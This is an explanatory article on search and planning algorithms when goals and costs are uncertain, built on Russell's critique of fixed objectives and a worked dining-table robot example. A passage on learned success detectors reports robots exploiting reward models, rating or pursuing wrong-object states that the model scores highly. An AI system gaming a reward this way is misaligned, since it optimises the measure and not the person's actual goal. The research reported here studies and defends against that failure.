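# Search and planning when the goal and the costs are uncertain and the machine can ask

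## Search, planning and the assumption of a known objective

Search and planning are branches of artificial intelligence that deal with choosing a sequence of actions before carrying it out. A program receives a description of the goal and a cost for each action, then looks for the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. Route finding is a familiar example. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) gives robot assembly planning, transportation scheduling and protein design as other examples, and calls combinatorial search perhaps the oldest established area of the field.

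Almost all of these programs treat the goal and the costs as correct. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks this is a mistake. He proposes rebuilding the methods so that the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and gets information from them while it works. The goal and the costs enter the algorithms in very few places, and what would have to change depends on where those places are.

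### The search problem

A search problem consists of a start state, the actions available in each state, the results of those actions, a goal test and a cost for each action. A state is a description of the situation, as detailed as the program needs. The goal test G(s) determines whether state s satisfies the goal. The cost c(s,a,s′) is the number assigned to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. *Heuristic Search*, a set of university slides (Turcotte, 2025), describes the goal states as those that "define successful outcomes", which is literally true because success in a search problem means only passing the goal test.

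Suppose a householder tells a robot to get the dining table ready for dinner, and there is a stack of papers on the table. Suppose also that laying the dishes costs 4, laying the cutlery costs 2, and moving the papers costs 1 if they go on a chair and 4 if they go in the cupboard. The robot has three plans worth considering.

| Plan | Where the papers end up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stacked on the table, as before | 4 + 2 = 6 |
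| B | On a chair | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| F | In the cupboard | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The designer's goal test checks only that the dishes and cutlery are on the table. All three plans pass it, so the robot should choose A. Nothing in the search problem represents whether the householder would call that table ready.

### Uniform-cost search and A*

Uniform-cost search and A* (pronounced "A-star") use the same procedure. Both keep a frontier, a list of states the program has reached but not yet explored, and for each state they record g, the lowest cost of any path found to it so far.

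1. Put the start state on the frontier with g = 0.
2. If the frontier is empty, report failure. Otherwise remove the state s with the lowest priority value f.
3. Apply the goal test. If G(s) is true, stop and return the path that led to s.
4. If not, take each action a available in s, work out the resulting state s′, and compute its cost so far as g(s) + c(s,a,s′).
5. If s′ is new, or if this path to it is cheaper than the one on record, store the path and put s′ on the frontier.
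6. Go back to line 2.

The program calls the goal test only at line 3 and the cost function only at line 4, and it uses their results without checking them.

Uniform-cost search sets f = g, so it explores states in order of their cost so far. The dining-table problem has twelve states if the robot moves the papers at most once: three places for the papers, with the dishes laid or not and the cutlery laid or not. The program first removes the seven states that cost less than 6, from the untouched room at 0 to "papers on the chair, dishes laid" at 5. All seven fail the goal test. At cost 6 it removes the state with the dishes, cutlery and papers on the table, finds that G(s) is true, and returns plan A. (The state with the papers in the cupboard and only the cutlery laid also costs 6 and may come off the frontier first, but it fails the goal test, so the result is the same.) The program stops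 with plan B still unexamined on the frontier at cost 7.

The same six lines would have returned B if the designer had also required the papers to be off the table, and F if the designer had required them to be in the cupboard. The procedure is correct in all three cases, provided no action has a negative cost.

Line 3 tests a state for the goal only when it comes off the frontier, because testing each state as soon as the program generates it can return a longer route than necessary. On the road map of Romania that many AI courses use, a search from Arad to Bucharest first generates Bucharest by way of Fagaras, at 450 kilometres. A program that tested for the goal then would stop there. Uniform-cost search waits until Bucharest comes off the frontier, so it finds the route through Pitesti, at 418 kilometres.

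According to lecture notes from Rhodes College, uniform-cost search takes into account only g, the cost of the path to a state, while A* uses f = g + h, where h estimates the cost from that state to a goal. For the dining table, an obvious h is the cost of laying whatever is still missing, which is 6 at the start, 4 once the cutlery is down, 2 once the dishes are down and 0 when both are. Every state with the papers still on the table has f = 6. With the papers on the chair f is 7, and with the papers in the cupboard it is 10. A* removes three or four states, compared with eight or nine for uniform-cost search, and also returns plan A.

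An estimate of this kind is an admissible heuristic if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Admissibility guarantees that the first goal state A* removes from the frontier is the cheapest. If A* were about to return a plan of cost C while a cheaper plan of cost C* existed, some state along the cheaper plan would still be on the frontier. Since h does not overestimate, that state's f would be at most C*, which is below C, so line 2 would have removed it first. This argument fails if h can overestimate. For example, adding 3 to the estimate for the two half-laid tables that still have papers on them raises their f to 9. A* then explores the chair states at 7 and returns B, although A costs less.

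In the dining-table run, A* never explores a state in which the robot has moved the papers. Its saving over uniform-cost search comes entirely from h, which estimates the distance to the goal the designer specified. If the householder does care about the papers, A* saves effort by skipping states that matter to the householder. Its plan is guaranteed to be optimal only for the goal test and costs that the designer supplied.

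### How planning differs

In search, a state can be a bare label such as the name of a city, but planning also describes what is true in each state. *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) gives the standard formulation, in which a state is a set of literals, statements that are either true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which add some literals and delete others. For example, "move the papers to the chair" might have the precondition *papers on table*, add *papers on chair*, and delete *papers on table* and *chair free*. The goal is also a set of literals, here *dishes on table* and *cutlery on table*, and the goal test checks that they are all true.

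This extra structure lets a planner build its own heuristic. The course notes *Heuristic Search* describe one method, which drops all preconditions and deletions so that every action is always available and every fact, once true, stays true. The planner then uses the cost of the best plan in this easier problem as its estimate. For a driver who starts in Sydney and has four more places to visit, the estimate is 4, one drive for each. The estimate cannot be too high, because any plan that works in the real problem also works in the easier one. For the dining table, the same method produces the h used above, so the designer doesn't have to supply it.

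The objective, however, is still given in advance. *Plan Interdiction Games* assigns a value to each goal literal and a cost to each action, and both are part of the problem, like the start state. A planner has more to reason with than a search program, but it does not reason about whether the goal is the right one.

### Russell's criticism of the standard model

Russell calls this arrangement the standard model: people define a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. His examples are a problem solver with a goal criterion and a cost function, and a reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards how to act. He finds the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics. He does not deny that the model has worked, but he objects that a sensible definition of human intelligence, acting to achieve one's objectives, was applied unchanged to machines. *Artificial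 Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a parallel essay by Russell, explains that this transfer fails because machines, unlike people, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives. They ought to pursue human objectives, which are found in people.

The argument depends on the empirical claim that, outside puzzles and board games, people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly. Ordinary route planners support this claim. A route planner asks for a start and a destination, and perhaps whether to avoid tolls. It does not usually ask whether the driver would like a scenic road or wants to keep away from a relative's house, and many drivers could not state how much extra time either would be worth to them. The goal can be as unclear as the cost. Someone who clicks on a town may want to drive to that exact spot or only to take the road that passes it.

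Default values can also make the costs wrong. Teaching code for search commonly gives every action a cost of 1 unless the programmer specifies something else. In the dining table example, A would then cost 2, and B and F would each cost 3, so the program would rank the chair and the cupboard equally even though nobody had decided that it should.

A designer can fix omissions that somebody has thought of by writing a better goal test. A line about papers would repair the dining-table example, and route planning with full preferences is an ordinary search problem with a complicated cost function. This approach works less well for a robot that meets a different room every evening, because the householder may not think of the papers until they matter, and the next omission will be something else. More capable search does not help either. With more actions to choose from, a program can only find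 a plan with the same or a lower total cost, as measured by the supplied costs, and the reduction may come from something that the goal test does not check.

Russell accepts a more technical reply, that uncertainty about the objective needs no new theory, but only where nothing can resolve the uncertainty. In that case a program can average over the possible objectives and optimize the average, which is itself a definite objective. He rejects the reply where the machine can get further evidence, and the dining table shows why he is right. Suppose the robot gives even odds that the papers may stay or that they must go into the cupboard, and that a table the householder rejects costs a further 20. Plan A then costs 6 + 10 = 16 on average and plan B costs 17, while F costs 10 whatever the householder wants, so F is the best plan in the averaged problem. But a robot that can ask first will carry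 out A half of the time and F the other half, at an average cost of 8. Asking therefore beats every plan in the averaged problem as long as the question costs less than 2. The averaged problem leaves out this option because it requires choosing one plan before any answer can arrive.

In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knows the objective. Russell finds this oversight odd. Researchers made the assumption even for problems such as recommending medical treatments, where the preferences of patients, families, doctors and insurers differ from case to case.

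### The rebuilding programme

Russell proposes replacing the standard model with a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour, including commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as the evidence. The general mathematical form is the assistance game, in which the human and the machine share one payoff that the human knows and the machine must learn. The standard model is the extreme case in which the machine knows the objective completely.

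Most existing algorithms do not have this form, so Russell wants to rebuild the field area by area. *2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), written with the staff of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, his research centre at Berkeley, lists search, game-playing, constraint satisfaction, logical planning and reinforcement learning among the branches to rebuild. A slide from Russell's 2021 lecture *The Future of AI* names the component in each area that designers have so far assumed to be known. This is the reward in reinforcement learning and the loss function in supervised learning. In both combinatorial search and planning, it is G(s) and c(s,a,s′), the functions at lines 3 and 4.

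The 2022 essay reduces the work in each area to two questions: how to formulate the machine's initial uncertainty about human preferences, and how to codify the flow of preference information from human to machine while the program is running. The progress report had called for something similar, a "natural" form of partial preference information with a matching "protocol" for passing it on, as well as new and efficient interactive algorithms. The algorithms were listed under future plans in 2020, and two years later Russell still counted rebuilding these areas among the open problems. According to the progress report, the wider field is unlikely to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one can replace it in practice.

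The programme also applies only to systems with an explicit goal test and explicit costs, such as route finders, schedulers and many robot planners. In the talk *AI*, Russell (2024) distinguishes large language models from the systems he had been criticizing. He argues that they learn to imitate people rather than optimize a fixed objective, and that they may pick up human goals and pursue them on their own account. Adding uncertainty to a goal test does not address that problem.

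In the dining table example, Russell's first question becomes which of the three finished tables the householder might accept, and how much they might mind having papers on a chair or out of sight in a cupboard. His second becomes how the robot should find this out, and at what point in the six lines it should stop to do so. The functions as written don't allow for either question. G(s) returns true or false and c(s,a,s′) returns a single number, so the program cannot record that the goal or the costs are still uncertain.

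## A goal test that can answer "unknown"

The simplest way to make a search program uncertain about the goal, as Russell wants, is to add a third value to the goal test. A relaxed goal test returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the machine can settle an "unknown" by asking the human.

Two sets of states define the test. The confirmed goals, G−, are the states that the machine knows to satisfy the goal. The possible goals, G+, are the states that it has not ruled out. The test returns "yes" inside G−, "no" outside G+, and "unknown" for everything in G+ but not in G−. The true goal set G, the one the human has in mind, lies between the two:

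G− ⊆ G ⊆ G+

A goal question asks the human whether a given state satisfies the goal. If the answer is "yes", the machine adds that state to G−. If it is "no", the machine removes the state from G+. G− therefore only grows and G+ only shrinks, and if they become equal, the machine has an ordinary goal test again. It rarely needs to ask that many questions, because most unknown states don't affect which plan is best. This method assumes that the answers are correct and that the true goal lies inside G+, and neither is certain with real people.

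In the dining-table example, nine of the twelve states lack dishes or cutlery, and the test returns "no" for them. In the other three, the table is set and the papers are on the table (plan A), on a chair (plan B) or in the cupboard (plan F). Suppose the robot knows that the householder would accept the papers in the cupboard but is unsure about the other two places. Then G− = {F} and G+ = {A, B, F}.

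Only line 3 of the search procedure has to change. On "yes" the program returns the path, on "no" it continues searching, and on "unknown" it can ask and then act on the answer. A* reaches table A first, at cost 6, and the robot asks about it. If the householder accepts A, the robot carries out that plan. Otherwise the search continues to table B, at cost 7, and the robot asks again. If the householder also refuses B, the search continues to F, at cost 10, where the robot doesn't need to ask. The final plan is optimal for the householder's actual goal, because A* would have reached any cheaper acceptable table earlier and received a "yes" there. The drawback is that in a larger problem the robot might have to ask about thousands of unknown states before the search reaches an acceptable one.

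### Boundary sets, candidate lists and probabilities

The number of questions the machine needs to ask depends on how it represents its uncertainty. If it has only the two boundary sets, each answer settles whether a single state is in G. With k unknown states, G could be any of 2^k sets, and the machine has no reason to prefer one over another.

But a person's wishes usually follow some rule, and the machine can keep a list of the rules it considers possible. In machine learning, the set of candidate rules still consistent with the evidence is called a version space. For the dining table, there might be three candidate rules.

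| Candidate goal | Table A (papers on table) | Table B (on a chair) | Table F (in cupboard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers may stay on the table | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Papers must leave the table | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Papers must be in the cupboard | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The confirmed goals are now the states that every remaining candidate accepts, and the possible goals are the states that at least one accepts. This gives the same G− and G+ as before, but one answer can now settle several states. If the householder says "no" to table B, both candidates that accept B are wrong, which leaves only the cupboard. That also rules out table A, although the robot never asked about it. In the same way, "yes" to table A confirms table B. "Yes" to B still leaves A unknown, and "no" to A leaves B unknown. In a realistic model, where a state also records the position of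 every fork, "no" to papers on a chair would settle a great many states at once.

The candidate list achieves this by assuming more. With F confirmed and A and B unknown, G could be any of four sets, but the table omits one of them, {A, F}. A householder who needs every chair for a guest might accept papers at the end of the table but not on a seat. That householder also says "no" to B, and the robot then puts the papers in the cupboard at cost 10, although plan A would have been acceptable at cost 6. The two boundary sets would still have allowed {A, F}.

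A probability distribution gives each candidate a weight. Suppose the robot gives 0.5 to "may stay", 0.3 to "must leave" and 0.2 to "must be in the cupboard". The probability that a table is acceptable is the total weight of the candidates that accept it, which is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for F. After "yes" to B, the robot drops the cupboard candidate and rescales the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The weights help the robot decide which question is worth asking, but somebody has to supply them. A candidate that starts with probability zero also stays at zero whatever the householder says.

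Planning researchers have worked with versions of all of these. In the 2023 paper *Goal Alignment*, the user states some, possibly not all, of the facts that make up the true goal. Adding a fact to a goal excludes states, so the states that satisfy the stated facts are the possible goals. The user also has a plan in mind and expects its outcome to contain every fact in the true goal. The paper takes this expectation to be correct, so any state that contains every fact in that outcome is a confirmed goal. The robot asks whether individual facts belong to the goal and tries to ask as few questions as it can. This approach requires the robot to have the user's own model of how actions work, which is a strong assumption outside a laboratory.

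*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to the intermediate states that the user expects a plan to pass through. The robot again keeps two sets, one of subgoals known to be wanted and one of subgoals known not to be wanted. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) is closer to a version space. Its algorithm looks for every task description that fits an expert's behaviour, then requests more examples of that behaviour to narrow the set. In the paper's warehouse problem, a robot has to alternate between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With the larger of two query settings, the algorithm converged on the correct set of solutions in every trial.

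A robot may also be given a goal in words without knowing which states satisfy it. In *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (2023), the robot learns when a relation such as "the block covers the target" holds by asking an expert yes-or-no questions about particular states. It then plans with what it has learned. The experiments were in simulation, and the expert never made a mistake.

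### The distance to the nearest possible goal

"Relaxed" already has another meaning in planning, where a relaxed problem is an easier version, usually one that ignores the actions' delete effects, that a planner solves to get a heuristic. The planner ignores part of a correct model of the actions to save time. A relaxed goal test doesn't change the action model, and its "unknown" marks information the machine actually lacks.

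*Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) defines relaxation broadly enough to include weakening the goal. The definition requires only that every solution to the original problem has a counterpart in the relaxed one that costs no more. Replacing the unknown G with G+ meets this condition, since any plan that ends in G also ends in G+. The distance to the nearest possible goal should therefore be an admissible heuristic, and a short proof confirms it.

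Let d(s,t) be the lowest cost of getting from state s to state t, and define

h(s) = the minimum of d(s,t) over all t in G+.

The true remaining cost, h\*(s), is the same minimum taken over G.

1. If no state in G is reachable from s, then h\*(s) is infinite and h(s) cannot exceed it.
2. Otherwise let t\* be the state in G that is cheapest to reach from s, so that h\*(s) = d(s,t\*).
3. Since G ⊆ G+, t\* is also in G+.
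4. The minimum over G+ is at most d(s,t\*), so h(s) ≤ h\*(s).

The proof holds for any true goal set G inside G+, so the heuristic is admissible for all of them and the machine can start an optimal search before it has asked anything. If a "no" later removes states from G+, the distance to the nearest remaining state can only stay the same or rise, so the old estimates remain admissible. The distance to the nearest state in G−, the set of confirmed goals, is an upper bound on the true remaining cost. At the start of the dining-table problem, the distances to the nearest states in G+ and G− are 6 and 10, so the best acceptable plan costs between 6 and 10.

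An admissible heuristic may save A* little or no work. If G+ contains every state, h is zero everywhere and A* becomes uniform-cost search. Ghallab and colleagues note that A* never expands more states with the higher of two admissible heuristics, provided it breaks ties in the same way. A large G+ keeps the estimate low. Suppose the householder will accept only the cupboard. If A* uses the distance to the nearest of the three possible tables, it removes all eight states with the papers on the table or a chair before it reaches F, for a total of nine to twelve states. If it uses the distance to F, it removes four to eight.

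The effect is worse in route finding. If a driver gives only the name of a town, every address in it is a possible goal. Suppose the edge of the town is 40 kilometres away and the address the driver wants is 46. The estimate guides the search to the edge of town and is zero from there on, so A* has to examine every junction in the town less than 46 kilometres from the start.

A large goal set can also make the heuristic slow to compute. If a neural network estimates the distance between two states, the program has to run it on a representative sample of the goal states and take the smallest result. In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal trained a network to estimate the distance to a whole set of states, described by the facts they share. They made training examples by taking a random walk, listing the facts true at its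 end, and deleting some of them at random. The method solved all 1,000 scrambled Rubik's cubes it was tested on, while a standard planner with 200 seconds per cube solved almost none. But these estimates can be too high, so the method doesn't guarantee an optimal plan.

Their program also refines its goal as it searches. It looks for a path to a set of states, then checks the end state against the full goal description. If the check fails, it tries a smaller set with more facts specified. A logic program does the checking here, but a "no" from a human would narrow the search in much the same way.

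### Planning with a belief over specifications

A goal test checks one state, but people often care about the order in which things happen. Someone who stacks a bowl on a plate has to put the plate down first. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) expresses such requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot has a probability distribution P(φ) over a finite set of formulas φ, any of which might be the true specification.

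A sequence of actions may satisfy some of the formulas and violate others, so it is unclear what it means to satisfy the whole distribution. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria. Let v(φ) be 1 if the sequence satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't. The table applies the criteria to the three dining-table plans, using the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from above.

| Criterion | What the robot maximizes | A | B | F |
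|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | v(φ) for the most probable formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | Σ v(φ) over all formulas | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ)v(φ) over all formulas | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.2 | Σ P(φ)v(φ) over the most probable formulas, until their probabilities reach 1 − δ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the robot breaks ties by cost, it carries out A under "most likely", B under "chance constrained" and F under the other two. The minimum-regret score equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the plan satisfies the true formula, so this criterion picks the plan with the highest p.

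Maximum coverage ignores the formulas' probabilities. In one synthetic example, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the robot from visiting a location that a third, with probability 0.8, requires it to visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas, while minimum regret satisfies the probable one. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when the robot has inferred the formulas from demonstrations.

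To plan with any of these criteria, the program keeps a record of the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied, and updates it after every step until the formula is satisfied or violated. An undecided formula means only that the task is unfinished, which is different from not knowing what the human wants. The program combines this record with the physical state to form a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which actions have uncertain results and earn rewards. Standard reinforcement learning can then solve it. In the worst case, the record grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

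The main experiment also involved setting a dinner table, with eight objects, three of which had to be stacked in order. The robot had inferred a distribution over 25 formulas from 30 human demonstrations. The true specification was only the fourth most likely of these. The researchers ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the record | Violations on the robot (of 20) | Violations in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
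|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the real ordering constraints, and a robot that relied on it got the order wrong about half the time. Adding a few more formulas removed almost all of the errors, even at δ = 0.3, where the three formulas did not include the true specification. Presumably, the three together imposed the missing constraint. The remaining 21 or 22 formulas added little safety, made the problem at least seven times larger, and made the robot's behaviour less varied.

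Hedging works here because one cautious way of setting the table satisfies nearly all the formulas and adds nothing to the plan's cost. It is less attractive when caution adds a lot to that cost. The minimum-regret plan always puts the papers in the cupboard, as the plan for the averaged problem did earlier. None of the four criteria includes the option of asking.

### Robots that ask whether they have succeeded

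An early experiment with real goal questions came from reinforcement learning, where a robot needs a signal when it has succeeded. Writing a program that recognizes success in a camera image is difficult, so researchers often train a classifier on examples of success and failure and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. But the robot tends to find situations unlike any of the examples, in which the classifier wrongly assigns a high probability of success.

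In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by having the robot ask the user whether a state it had reached counted as success. They gave the robot 80 images of successful outcomes for each task. At fixed intervals during training, it showed the user an image of the state, and the program retrained the classifier with the user's answer. They combined this with an earlier technique that treats everything the robot has seen so far as an example of failure, and tested each part separately, measuring the percentage of successes over ten trials.

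| Task | Questions | Training time | Questions and own experience | Questions only | Own experience only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in a gap on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

With the questions, the robot succeeded at the mug task, which it had failed without them, and succeeded more often at the book task. It learned to drape the cloth equally well without them. Ten trials per task is a small sample. The user had to give only 75 answers over about 19,000 steps of training. The shelf had several gaps, and the robot usually used the nearest. A single picture of the desired result could not have allowed for that, but a goal test accepts any state in the goal set.

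Of the states reached since the last question, the robot asked about the one that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. Singh and colleagues found that asking about the state the classifier was least certain of worked poorly. The robot is trained to seek out highly rated states, so the harmful errors are states that the classifier rates highly but the user would reject. In terms of the two boundaries, the robot was asking about the possible goals it was about to aim for. The researchers still considered needing about 50 questions per task a limitation, particularly because nothing learned on one task carried over to the next.

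Much recent work tries to test for success without asking a person. Several groups now use vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, to detect from video whether a robot has succeeded. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a detector of this kind replaced the keyboard signal a person had used to mark success on three real-robot tasks. People still corrected the robot's movements, though less often as training went on.

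How well this works depends on the accuracy of the judge. *RoboReward* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of a reward model and the performance of the robots trained with it. Estimates of that accuracy vary widely. In *TOPReward* (2026), the best model had a 0.965 probability of rating a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, measured on 279 recorded attempts. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors, and the best had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. These results are compatible because ranking attempts is easier than choosing a cutoff for success, and the tasks also differed. The detectors in *FailBench* did well when success was a visible movement of an object, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on close contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the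 detectors tended to report success, whereas a relaxed goal test would return "unknown".

Training makes such errors more serious. *Robometer* (2026) found that the RoboReward model often gave full marks to a robot that was handling the wrong object. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Robometer, the model proposed as an improvement. In a simulated drawer-opening task, all five training runs with Robometer as the reward increased both the success rate and the rate at which the robot went for the wrong object. Five runs with the simulator's own record of success as the reward improved the success rate at least as much and left the rate of wrong-object failures unchanged. Singh and colleagues' robot would have shown its user this kind of state, in which the model rates a wrong drawer highly.

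Many of these systems produce a probability and then discard most of the information in it. *PAKT* (2026), which covers four assembly tasks, gives a reward of 1 if the classifier's estimate is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so it treats an estimate of 0.84 the same as 0.01. In *EvoHIL* (2026), the classifier can trigger a reward, but only a person can label a state as a success for later training, so the classifier cannot reinforce its own mistakes. The training data counts every unconfirmed state as a failure, including real successes that the person missed or was slow to mark, so the classifier tends to underestimate success.

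## Costs known only within bounds, and when the search may stop

The relaxed goal test does not change line 4 of the search procedure, where the program still adds an exact cost for every action. People can rarely supply exact costs. A householder may know that papers on a chair are a small nuisance but not know whether avoiding it is worth one unit of the robot's effort or three.

The simplest way to record this is to give each action two numbers, a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with the true cost somewhere between them. An exact cost is the special case in which l = u. The bounds add up along a plan. If plan π consists of actions a₁ to aₙ, then

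L(π) = l(a₁) + … + l(aₙ) and U(π) = u(a₁) + … + u(aₙ),

and the true cost C(π) lies between L(π) and U(π).

Suppose that laying the dishes and cutlery on the dining table is a single step, and that the robot has to move the papers first because it can't reach them once the table is laid. These bounds, like the earlier costs, are only illustrative.

| Action | Cost bounds |
|---|---|
| Lay the table around the papers | [5, 8] |
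| Lay a clear table | [5, 6] |
| Move the papers to a chair | [1, 3] |
| Move the papers to the cupboard | [4, 5] |

Plan A, which leaves the papers on the table, therefore costs between 5 and 8. Plan B, which uses the chair, costs between 6 and 9, and plan F, which uses the cupboard, costs between 9 and 11. The exact costs from before (6, 7 and 10) fall inside these ranges. The robot still knows that the householder would accept F and is still unsure about A and B.

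### The combined procedure

When the costs are known only within bounds and the goal is described by two boundary sets, the search has to track more than one promising plan. The incumbent is the plan with the lowest upper bound on cost among those found so far that end in a confirmed goal.

1. Put the empty plan on the frontier with L = U = 0, and start an empty list of confirmed plans. Until there is an incumbent, treat its upper bound as infinite.
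2. If the frontier is empty and there is no incumbent, report failure. If the incumbent's U is no higher than the L of every path on the frontier and every other confirmed plan, return the incumbent.
3. If any path on the frontier has an L below the incumbent's U, remove the one with the lowest L. If there is none, the only remaining rivals are confirmed plans, so ask a cost question about the incumbent or a rival, update the bounds and go back to step 2.
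4. Apply the relaxed goal test to the state at the end of the path. On "unknown", ask the goal question. If the result is "yes", add the path to the confirmed plans and go back to step 2.
5. If the result is "no", extend the path with each available action, adding l to L and u to U. Put the extended path on the frontier unless it returns to a state it has already visited, or the program has kept another path to the same state whose U is no higher than the new path's L.
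6. Go back to step 2.

In step 3, the program asks whether a state is a goal only if the path to it might cost less than the incumbent. If the robot already has an acceptable plan that costs at most 8, and carrying the papers to the study would cost at least 8, it never asks whether they could go there. An A* version also adds to each L the distance to the nearest possible goal, computed from the lower cost bounds, and this estimate remains admissible.

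When the procedure stops at step 2, the plan π it returns is optimal for every objective the robot still considers possible. To see why, choose any costs within the bounds, any goal set between G− and G+, and any other plan ρ that reaches this goal set.

1. Plan π ends in a confirmed goal, so it reaches the chosen goal set, and it costs at most U(π).
2. If ρ is on the list of confirmed plans, step 2 has checked that L(ρ) is at least U(π), so ρ costs no less than π.
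3. If the first part of ρ is still on the frontier, that part alone costs at least U(π). The remaining steps cannot lower the total, because no cost is negative.
4. If ρ passes through a confirmed goal where the search stopped, it contains a complete confirmed plan. This is either π or a plan covered by point 2, so again ρ costs no less than π.
5. If step 5 dropped the first part of ρ, then either ρ contains a loop, which can be cut out, or the program kept another path to the same state that costs no more under any of the possible costs. Making the change gives a plan that costs no more than ρ and ends in the same state. The argument then applies to the new plan. Each change leaves fewer of ρ's original steps to check, so the process ends in one of the earlier cases.

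The guarantee depends on the householder answering correctly and on the true costs lying within the bounds. The program also needs more memory than ordinary search. A* keeps only the cheapest path to each state, while this program has to keep every path that might turn out cheapest. Ten towns in a row, each joined to the next by two roads with overlapping bounds, can leave 2⁹ = 512 such paths. Dias and Clímaco gave algorithms for finding the paths that cannot yet be ruled out when the cost of each link is only partly known. They had in mind cases where the data are imprecise, a decision maker's values change, or several decision makers disagree.

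### The dining table with uncertain costs

Suppose the householder will refuse A and accept B.

| Path removed from the frontier | L | Goal test | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plan | 0 | no | none |
| Papers on a chair | 1 | no | none |
| Papers in the cupboard | 4 | no | none |
| A | 5 | unknown; the householder says "no" | none |
| B | 6 | unknown; the householder says "yes" | B, U = 9 |

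Only F is left, with a lower bound of 9. B costs at most 9, so the robot stops and carries out B. It has asked two goal questions and no cost questions, and it still doesn't know exactly what B costs. If the householder had refused B as well, the robot would have carried out F.

If the householder instead accepts A, the three candidate rules from earlier imply that B is acceptable too. (With only the two boundary sets, the robot would have to ask about B, because B's lower bound of 6 is below A's upper bound of 8.) The robot can rule out F, which costs at least 9, because A costs between 5 and 8. But B costs between 6 and 9, so either A or B could cost less, and no further question about the goal can settle which.

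The robot can now ask about costs. If the householder says that laying the table around the papers costs 6 or less, A is optimal. If the answer is 7, B might still be cheaper by 1. The robot could instead ask what it costs to move the papers to the chair. If the answer is 3, B costs at least 8 and A is optimal. If the answer is 1, B costs between 6 and 7, and the robot still can't tell which plan is cheaper.

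The robot can also stop asking and carry out A. Regret is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best plan under the true objective. A costs at most 8 and B at least 6, so the regret is at most 2. The robot can calculate this limit at any point in the search by subtracting the lowest remaining L from the incumbent's U. Even perfect knowledge of the costs could save no more than this limit, which is 2 here, so the robot should not ask a cost question that would trouble the householder more than that.

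### Choosing by worst cost or by worst regret

A robot that stops asking before it has proved a plan optimal needs a rule for choosing one. It could pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, or it could use minimax regret, which picks the plan with the lowest worst-case regret.

| Route | Bounds | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | [4, 9] | 9 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Second | [6, 8] | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

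Minimizing the worst cost selects the second route, while minimizing the worst regret selects the first. The second route's worst regret occurs when it costs 8 and the first would have cost 4. The worst-cost criterion doesn't account for that difference because it compares only the highest possible cost of each route.

Worst cost is the better rule when there is a hard limit. A driver who has 8 hours to catch a ferry should take the second route, which is certain to arrive in time. Without such a limit, worst regret usually suits a machine that acts on someone's behalf better, because it measures the most the person could lose through the machine's choice. Neither rule uses probabilities. If every cost within the bounds were equally likely, the first route would average 6.5 and the second 7, which also favours the first. The "minimum regret" criterion of Shah and colleagues is different because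 it takes an average.

The difference matters when the combined procedure stops early, because the incumbent is the confirmed plan with the lowest worst cost. Here the incumbent is the second route, which risks a regret of 4, while the first risks only 3. A robot that stops early should therefore compare the worst regrets of all its confirmed plans. The two rules agree once the robot has proved a plan optimal, because that plan's upper bound is no higher than any other plan's lower bound, which gives it both the lowest worst cost and a worst regret of zero.

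### Steps that two plans share

Subtracting the bounds on one plan's total cost from those on another's overstates the worst regret when the plans share a step whose cost is uncertain. Suppose both routes begin on the same toll road, and the toll is somewhere between 0 and 20. The bounds become [4, 29] and [6, 28], and subtracting them gives worst regrets of 23 and 24. But the driver pays the same toll on either route, so the true worst regrets are still 3 and 4. A program that compares only the totals would ask about the toll, although no answer could change the choice.

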